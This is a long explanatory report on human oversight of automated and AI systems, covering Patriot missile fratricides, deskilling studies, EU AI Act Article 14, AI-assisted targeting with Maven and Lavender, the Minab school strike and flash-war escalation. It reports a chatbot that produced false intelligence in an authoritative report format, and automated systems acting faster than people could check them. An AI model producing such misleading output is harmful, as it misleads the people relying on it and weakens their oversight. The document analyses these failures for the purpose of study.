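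John Hawley, an army psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. According to his *Patriot Wars* (2017), the automatic mode came from Safeguard, which was designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where there are friendly aircraft and objects are easier to mistake for one another. The army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to trust it after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Hawley warned of the risks in a 1992 paper, with little effect.

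On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Patriot missile battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment should have answered a coded radio signal but did not. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected a power failure that the aircrew could not see. The Patriot battery was also operating without its usual communications. Its crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired on the jet.

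Commanders then told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before the system fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track, which Patriot reported as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the non-existent target and found a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The safeguard failed because the person using it did not predict how the software would respond to his order.

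The investigators emphasised different causes:

- **US Central Command** blamed the Tornado's IFF failure and found that the crew had acted within the rules and without negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).
- **The British inquiry** also blamed the equipment failure. But the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too wide and its rules of engagement not robust enough. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* lists crew training and firing doctrine as further factors.
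- **The Defense Science Board (2005)**, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, criticised the IFF system, poor communication between air defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating in which the army had trained crews to trust the software.

Hawley agrees about the training, writing that it rewarded crews for completing drills and taught them little about when to doubt the system. Automation bias is only a partial explanation, because the crews did what the army had taught them to do.

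The Defense Science Board also pointed out that Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, among some 41,000 flights by American and allied aircraft. Suppose the system fires at every enemy missile, and q is the chance that it wrongly fires at a friendly aircraft on any one flight. The share of its targets that really are missiles is then

9 / (9 + 41,000q).

Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is an error rate (q) of about 1 in 20,000, so 82% of the targets were missiles. If q had been 1 in 1,000, the share would have been 18%. With the actual error rate but 900 enemy missiles, it would have been 99.8%. Crews could trust the same software almost completely in a heavy missile attack and still need to question it in Iraq. The Defense Science Board concluded that the automatic approach suited a different kind of war from the one in Iraq.

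### Skill

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In the three months before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

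The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so the drop is worrying. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to nearly 1,400, so the doctors may have been busier or seen different patients. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients in the later period, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before. Since AI usually increases detection in trials, this suggests that something else had changed too. The drop could also reflect less careful searching by doctors who had become used to prompts, rather than lost skill.

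A trial that Anthropic published in January 2026 tested whether AI assistance affects how well people learn a new skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, on which the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

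The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, a skill people need to supervise AI-written code. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write everything, but both groups chose their own approach, so other differences between them might explain this. The trial covered one short session with a chat assistant, followed immediately by the quiz. It does not show how much people forget over time or what happens to programmers who already know their tools.

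Some skills fade more than others. In a 2014 study led by Stephen Casner, 16 airline pilots flew a simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to deteriorate, but supports her concern about diagnosis.

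Bainbridge also warned that automated plants relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would lack this experience. Employers who hire fewer beginners because AI does their work could make that problem worse.

### Where automation and human–machine teams do better

Aviation is the strongest counterexample to general pessimism about automation. The management scientist Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimated that the worldwide risk of death on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Autopilots and automatic flight protections improved greatly over that time. Engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and training also improved, so automation can't explain the whole gain. But any harm from pilots' weaker skills was clearly much smaller than the total improvement.

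Accidents of the kind Bainbridge described still happen. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled the plane, which could still fly, and did not recognise the stall. The plane hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

In some tasks the machine does better without human help. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn et al., 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Distrusting an automated system can also be fatal. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, although, according to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

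Whether a supervisor improves on the machine depends on how well the person can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Let a be the share of cases the machine gets right, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and o the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overrides. The team's accuracy is

a + (1 − a)c − ao,

so the person helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than ao. Suppose someone corrects half of the machine's errors and overrides 5% of its right answers. With a machine that is right 80% of the time, the team reaches 86%. With one that is right 95% of the time, the same person lowers accuracy to just under 93%.

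In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that teams of people and AI usually beat people alone, but on average did worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds in pictures, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the team did worse than the AI alone.

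Dividing the work between people and AI can help more than having one check the other. In a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women, AI sorted breast scans by risk, and radiologists read the riskiest ones twice and most others once. They found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings than in the usual arrangement, where two radiologists read every scan. The trial had no AI-only group, so it doesn't show how the AI would have done alone.

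### Training, practice and interface design

*Not by Widgets Alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that after the Patriot shootdowns Hawley's team recommended more effective operator control and more expert crews. The army added scenarios like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes recurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Training seems to help most with failures that instructors already know about. The doctors in the ChatGPT trial had also received training, but wrong suggestions still lowered their scores.

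Bainbridge proposed that operators run the process by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator if that would be too dangerous or expensive. Airlines do both to some extent, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to let pilots fly manually when conditions allow. Hospitals could schedule some examinations without AI, but those patients might lose the benefit of the tool. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge suggested also teaching general problem-solving methods. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

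Interface design can address attention and trust more directly. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail in obvious ways and to make decisions using methods and speeds that operators can follow. Airport X-ray machines counter the rarity of real threats by inserting images of fake weapons and then telling screeners whether they spotted the fakes. An interface can also require people to give their own answer before they see the machine's. In a 2021 experiment led by Zana Buçinca, such designs reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them least. These designs also take time, which a Patriot crew with one minute may not have.

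AI agents make supervision harder. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that operators understand agents less well and have less time to intervene, because agents are opaque and because they adapt and delegate to other agents. Operators can learn when to trust a system only if it behaves consistently, and an agent that accumulates memory may change from week to week. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices but did not assess whether people can supervise such agents, because that requires separate experiments with human operators.

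### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Companies must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from cameras, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

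These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It is therefore too early to know how well Article 14 works.

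The article covers much of what effective oversight requires, but it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. Knowing about automation bias also offers little protection against it, as the trained doctors' results suggest. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. They also recommend that someone other than the front-line overseer look for patterns across many decisions, which may reveal faults that are almost invisible in a single case.

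Article 14 does not explicitly require companies to test their overseers with planted errors or to compare the team's accuracy with that of the machine alone. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so its oversight duties would not apply to a system like Patriot.

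## Human approval in AI-assisted military targeting

A Patriot crew may have a minute to judge an object in flight, but most targets in an air campaign are buildings, which planners can choose and check days or even years before an attack. Armed forces increasingly do this work with *decision-support systems*, software that gathers information and recommends actions, such as striking a particular target, for a person to approve. Governments often cite this human in the loop as reassurance. The protection that approval gives depends on what information the approver can see and how much time they have to review it.

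### The kill chain

Military planners call the steps from noticing a possible target to hitting it the *kill chain*. American doctrine has six:

1. **Find:** a sensor or an analyst detects something that might be a target.
2. **Fix:** analysts work out what it is and exactly where it is.
3. **Track:** they keep watch on it, in case it moves or changes.
4. **Target:** planners choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, take legal advice and ask a commander for approval.
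5. **Engage:** a crew fires.
6. **Assess:** analysts check what the weapon hit and whether to strike again.

For a *dynamic* target, such as a missile launcher on a road, all this may take minutes. For a *deliberate* target, such as a naval base, planners finish the first four steps in advance and keep the target on a list.

Decision-support systems are used mostly in those first four steps. They can pick out vehicles in satellite images, combine reports about the same place, rank possible targets and suggest a weapon for each. People still approve the target and fire, but the approver normally sees only the targets the software proposed and the evidence it retrieved. An approver reading a convincing file on a naval base has little reason to search online for a school at the same address.

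### Maven Smart System

The best-known American example is Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Military Times reports that the inputs include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and that the software classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans.

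The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. By then Maven also included Anthropic's model Claude, which ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who starts from such a draft reads the case for a strike before looking for objections. Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus.

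The claimed savings in staff and time are large. A 2024 study from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, reported that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match the work of the roughly 2,000 targeting staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison probably overstates the software's benefit, because the corps was working in exercises and the Iraq staff in a real war. Bloomberg reported the same year that one targeting officer could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said that before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

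These figures measure output and don't show how many of the targets were correct. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The test measured only the recognition of objects in images, and the algorithms have changed since, so its results don't show how often current target lists are wrong.

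### Lavender

Israel's army used a system called Lavender to identify people, rather than buildings, as targets, according to the Israeli magazine +972. Its April 2024 report relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said that Lavender scored almost every adult in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

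Staff checked a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender's lists by hand and found that about 90% were correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, since the armed groups had no women in such roles.

If the 10% error rate held across all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking each target's sex would catch only the women among them. According to the officers, the people listed by mistake included police officers, relatives of militants and men who happened to share a militant's name. An officer needs the raw intelligence and more than 20 seconds to find errors like these. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the magazine's description of the officers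 as a "rubber stamp".

The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Part of the dispute is about wording, because software that cross-references sources can easily produce a ranked list. There is also a factual dispute about what the analysts did, which outsiders have no records to settle.

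### Eighty-six seconds

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. Commentators often divide one number by the other:

24 × 60 × 60 / 1,000 ≈ 86 seconds.

War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, presents this as the time available for each targeting decision. It would be the average review time if one reviewer had handled every target, one after another and without sleep, and had seen none of them before the war began, each of which is unlikely.

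Several teams with time to prepare could have spent much longer on each target. If ten teams had worked 12 hours a day for four days before the attack, they would have had 480 team-hours for 1,000 targets, or about 29 minutes each. The real staffing is secret, so these numbers only illustrate how sensitive the result is to staffing and preparation time. Some decisions could also have taken well under 86 seconds, if a commander approved a long list in a single meeting.

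Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list compiled over decades, and that reviewers would have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strikes. According to The New Indian Express, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days after negotiations with Iran collapsed. These accounts roughly describe a hurried schedule with too few days and staff, a shortage that the 86-second figure does not measure.

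The pace of the strikes matters because, at a thousand targets a day (about 42 an hour), crews have struck many more targets from the same list by the time anyone has looked into the first mistake.

### The school at Minab

One of the first day's targets was a two-storey building in Minab, in southern Iran, that housed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. American intelligence listed the building as part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds on the morning of a school day.

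The site was once part of the compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and that by 2018 it had painted walls and a football pitch. The school had a website and was active on social media. A naval installation still stood less than 100 yards away.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes to the building and recorded them in 2019, but in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the people who planned strikes never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected its entry in the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes this database, known as MIDB, as a system from the 1980s that relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late.

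Maven received the entry along with many others, and the building became a recommended target for the first day. It passed the later human reviews. Officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that these reviewers had been highly confident the site was military.

Having multiple reviewers gave little protection because they all worked from the same mistake. If five reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of catching an error, the chance that all five miss it is about 3%. But if they all rely on one record and none of them looks beyond it, five reviewers are no more likely than one to catch an error in it.

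Two further checks might have brought in other evidence. Commanders can ask for *target vetting*, an optional review of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The Pentagon also had teams of civilian harm specialists, who map the civilians around a target and look for less dangerous ways to strike it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these teams, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. Reviewing 1,000 targets at half an hour each would take a team of ten about 50 hours, but would take one person 500. No specialist reviewed the Minab site, which the inquiry's officials attributed partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of the planning.

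The officials said some Central Command staff also expected Maven to warn them about outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. If Maven had no such function, the lack of a warning was no evidence that the intelligence was sound, but staff may have taken it as a sign that someone had checked the file. If the officials' account is accurate, this is an example of automation bias.

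Counts of the dead differ:

| Source | Reported deaths |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times, September 2026 | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials | At least 168, including more than 100 children under 12 |

In late November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report drawing on The Atlantic, put the number at more than 170.

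### Whether people or software were at fault

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who gathered intelligence and built the target lists. They say current AI tools mostly help identify unknown or moving targets, whereas planners had put the Minab compound on their list in advance. They also think AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since comparing old and new satellite images, or just searching the internet, might have revealed the school.

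The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three people, supports part of this view. The CIA had misidentified the building, and the databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy's old address. One intelligence officer raised doubts, but the strike went ahead. People therefore hit the wrong building because of an outdated record, even though they had a much shorter list of targets and used no language model.

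A Palantir spokesperson also denied responsibility, saying the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Both statements are compatible with the claim that staff relied too much on Maven. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data, but said users often form their own understanding of what a tool does, which may differ from the contract.

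The reported evidence best fits a human error that the AI-assisted process failed to catch and may have helped turn into an attack. Even a shorter list prepared by hand might well have included the site, because the Guard's navy was a high priority. But Maven let people prepare a very long list very quickly, and some of its users mistakenly thought it was also checking the intelligence. No public evidence shows that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

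The Pentagon could settle some of these points by publishing its inquiry. The inquiry began in March, and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. The military had also delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and a Senate draft is also meant to force its release. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not given a cause for the strike, according to 72news.ru.

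Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike the same day at Lamerd. The investigators, whose findings are not binding, said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the Minab target and that this "went beyond negligence".

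### The Chinese ship

The false information at Minab was old and came from people, but in another case that spring, an AI chatbot generated new false information. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that the American military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East based on an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

An analyst in the special operations forces had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that the chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. Readers had learned to trust this format, which normally indicates that a trained person has weighed the sources, but the AI reproduced it without that work.

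Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials decided to look at the report more closely, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. They found that an analyst had used a chatbot to help write it and that its description of the cargo was wrong, so they called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report had "almost started a war", though it is impossible to know how China would have reacted. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used.

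People caught this error, so the case partly supports human oversight. The officials had time to question the report, a reason to be careful with a Chinese ship, and the authority to stop the boarding. It is unclear why they took a second look, which matters because a routine check should catch other errors too, whereas a hunch might not. Intelligence officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for verifying what AI tools produce.

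Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor analysts have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see where the information came from.

### Whether AI makes strikes more precise

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it should spare civilians, because software can compare more images and records than any staff could read. Modern missiles are very precise at hitting the coordinates they receive, and the Tomahawks at Minab presumably did so. Choosing the right coordinates is a separate problem, and AI helps with it only if the data are good.

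Even a real improvement in choosing targets may not lower the number of civilians killed. That number is

K = N × k,

where N is the number of strikes and k is the average number of civilians killed in each. If AI halves k but allows an army to carry out three times as many strikes, K still rises by half. The extra strikes might shorten a war and save lives later, though nobody has shown that they did so in Iran.

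Airwars, an organisation that records civilian deaths in war, has tried to test the claim that AI reduces civilian harm by studying past American strikes. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition algorithms in December 2017. He found that civilian harm increased when the military began using AI, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The Intercept published a version as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

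The military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so Shabibi could not compare AI-assisted strikes with others and had to rely on what changed around the time the software arrived. Two other things also changed then. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) reports that in 2017 the Pentagon lowered the threshold for drone strikes in Somalia, let lower-ranking officers approve them and relaxed the standard of certainty about civilian casualties. The number of strikes also rose, from 48 in Barack Obama's eight years as president (6 a year) to 219 in Donald Trump's first four (about 55 a year), according to The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*.

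Either change could have raised the number of deaths without any contribution from AI. A better test would compare deaths per strike in 2018 with deaths per strike in the months of 2017 after the rules were loosened but before Maven arrived. Few strikes took place in those months, so even this comparison would be very uncertain. The study doesn't support the claim that AI made strikes in Somalia safer, but it can't establish that AI made them more dangerous.

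Shabibi also describes a strike that shows how AI might add to the danger. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, most American surveillance was trained on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and badly injured a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home, a claim the military rejected. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle but could not determine whether the men inside were a threat. Without that detection, the commander might never have had to decide whether to attack them.

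The evidence in favour of AI is also thin. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers. Ukrainian drone makers, who are highly experienced, are cautious. Ihor Matviyuk of the drone company Aero Center told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because of camouflage, and that an operator always orders the final strike. He thought it more useful in large offensives against unconcealed targets, and many of Iran's fixed bases would fit that description.

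### What the rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon can field such a weapon, usually after a review by senior officials.

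American diplomats have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. This flexibility is sensible for a navy that may have seconds to shoot down a missile. But the word sets no minimum for how much time or evidence the approver must have, or for how many errors the approver should catch.

The directive also covers little of what happened at Minab. Maven is not a weapon, and a Tomahawk that flies to coordinates chosen by people is not autonomous under this definition. The attack could satisfy the requirement for human judgement even though the judgement was wrong.

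Critics of autonomous weapons usually prefer the term *meaningful human control*, which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The term has no agreed definition, but the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018. The system, including the people and institutions around it, must respond to the relevant moral reasons, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for the result.

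The Minab strike seems to fail the first condition, because the presence of children was a decisive reason not to strike and the targeting process did not respond to it, although an analyst had recorded the change to the site. On the second condition, Karen Gibson, a retired general who once directed Central Command's intelligence, said that a commander would ultimately be responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". More than eight months after the strike, the government had not publicly named a commander as responsible.

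States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling on the group to finish this work, and the United States and Russia were among the five that voted against. The group's mandate ran to the end of 2026, with a report due at the convention's review conference that November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by 2026.

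Even a successful treaty might not cover systems like Maven and Lavender. The experts' draft deals with weapons that identify or select a target and attack it without a human operator's intervention, but a person still approves the attack when using decision-support software. A 2023 political declaration led by the United States applies to military AI in general. It asks states to train the people who use or approve such AI, partly to reduce automation bias, but it isn't legally binding.

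The laws of war already contain a more useful standard for these cases. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. The duty is the same whether a person or a program suggested the target, and verification is harder to satisfy with a signature than approval is. Lawyers can still disagree about what is feasible, particularly when a government has itself chosen to attack at short notice. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but accepts many of its rules in some form.

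### Proposals to redesign the review

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Most proposals now try to improve what happens before someone approves a target.

The simplest check is an automatic comparison between the target database and independent sources, such as public maps. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian buildings, and the check flags 90% of those and 5% of the valid targets. Staff would then investigate about 59 sites, including nine of the ten errors. Ten people, each taking an hour per site, would finish in about six hours. A check like this could have been practical even on the compressed schedule before the war.

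The check depends on the quality of the outside data. Maps are incomplete in many countries, and an army that knows a school label will protect a building has a reason to label its depots as schools. People therefore need to investigate flags, and they should not treat the absence of a flag as proof that a site is military.

Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, mentions dozens of adjustments to Maven and new public data on where civilians are. It reports that some defence officials and experts privately think a repeat of Minab is still quite likely. No outside body has published a test of the new checks.

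War on the Rocks goes further and proposes using AI as a "red team" that would continually argue against each recommended target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. It distinguishes between whether a strike would be lawful and whether it would be wise, using the example of an enemy commander whom an army could lawfully kill but who is secretly discussing a ceasefire. No database entry can settle whether killing him would be wise, so a person has to decide, but software could at least make sure that person knows about the talks.

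The article also sets out the main objections. Software may already have narrowed the options before the commander sees any of them, and examining its reasoning could use up the time it saved. Commanders might also come to trust the red team as uncritically as they trusted the original recommendation. The article treats these as problems for designers to solve. That may be too optimistic about the last, since a red team that rarely objects could make commanders more confident without making them more careful. The military could test this by planting false targets in exercises, much as airports test X-ray screeners.

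*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* calls for a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Like a market circuit breaker, the pause would begin before anyone had fully explained the failure. An army at war can't stop everything without giving its enemy time to recover, but it could suspend a category of strikes, such as those on buildings whose records nobody has recently checked. The trigger would also need to be outside the Pentagon's control. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, but the government had still not accepted responsibility in September.

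Some of the most promising measures need no new AI. The military could connect its intelligence databases, make target vetting compulsory, restore the civilian-harm teams and refuse to strike any building that nobody has examined in recent images. Each measure would have given someone a chance to find the school. They would also have shortened the first day's target list or delayed the attack, but the administration had asked for an overwhelming assault at once.

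## The comparison between market crashes and accidental war

The staff who approved the Minab target had at least hours to question it. Some military writers expect automated weapons to fight one another so fast that commanders will have only seconds, and they often cite the stock market as a preview.

### Flash war, battlefield singularity and hyperwar

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, is the best-known proponent of the comparison. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he pointed out that automated trading had produced flash crashes and that regulators had managed the risk with circuit breakers, which battlefields lack. He used the term *flash war* for an accidental armed escalation that opposing automated systems drive before leaders can intervene. It could happen even if people still ran most of both armies, as long as a few automated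 systems on each side reacted to each other.

The *battlefield singularity* is a predicted point at which human cognition can no longer keep pace with the speed of decisions and the tempo of combat in general. In a CNAS (2017) report on the writings of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), Elsa Kania found that "certain PLA thinkers" expected such a point. She acknowledged that much of her research was speculative, according to the NZ Herald. The PLA's newspaper has since warned that autonomous decision-making may struggle in fast-changing combat, the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025) reported. Scharre also uses the term, but he told Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that he thinks the shift will take decades.

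The idea of *hyperwar* comes from John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the article in which they set out the idea, in which swarms of uncrewed weapons choose and attack targets in real time. Elsewhere, Husain and Allen predicted "the minimization of human decision-making" in the vast majority of the processes war requires. In *AI Will Change War* (2021), they urged the United States to reorganise its forces around safer and more explainable AI to keep its advantage.

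If people still direct nearly all of a war, that is evidence against the singularity and hyperwar, but much weaker evidence against flash war, which could begin in one automated part of the conflict.

### How two automated defences could escalate

The argument for a flash war runs as follows:

1. Rival states automate some of their responses, because a slower defence might lose.
2. Each system reacts to the other, so together they form a loop that neither state designed.
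3. Neither state can test the loop in advance, because it does not have the other's software.
4. The exchange grows faster than commanders can notice it, understand it and stop it.

Suppose two states, North and South, guard opposite shores of a strait with automated batteries of 24 missiles each. Both governments want to deter attacks, so each sets its battery to fire two missiles for every one the other side launches, 20 seconds after detecting the launch. Then a faulty sensor registers a falling drone as an attack, and North's battery fires one missile.

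| Seconds after the first launch | Battery | Missiles fired |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | North | 1 |
| 20 | South | 2 |
| 40 | North | 4 |
| 60 | South | 8 |
| 80 | North | 16 |
| 100 | South | 14 (all it has left) |
| 120 | North | 3 (all it has left) |

Both batteries have fired everything they have after two minutes. If the officers in charge need five minutes to intervene, the exchange ends three minutes before they can stop it. Everything except the faulty sensor worked as its owners intended.

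More generally, if North's battery fires *a* missiles for each one South launches, and South's fires *b* for each one North launches, a full round of replies multiplies the volley by *ab*. The exchange grows if *ab* is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less than 1. North knows *a*, but South keeps *b* secret and can change it overnight. With *a* = 2, the volleys would shrink by a fifth each round if *b* were 0.4 and quadruple if *b* were 2. North could test its battery thousands of times against a simulated enemy and learn little about the real one if it had guessed *b* wrongly.

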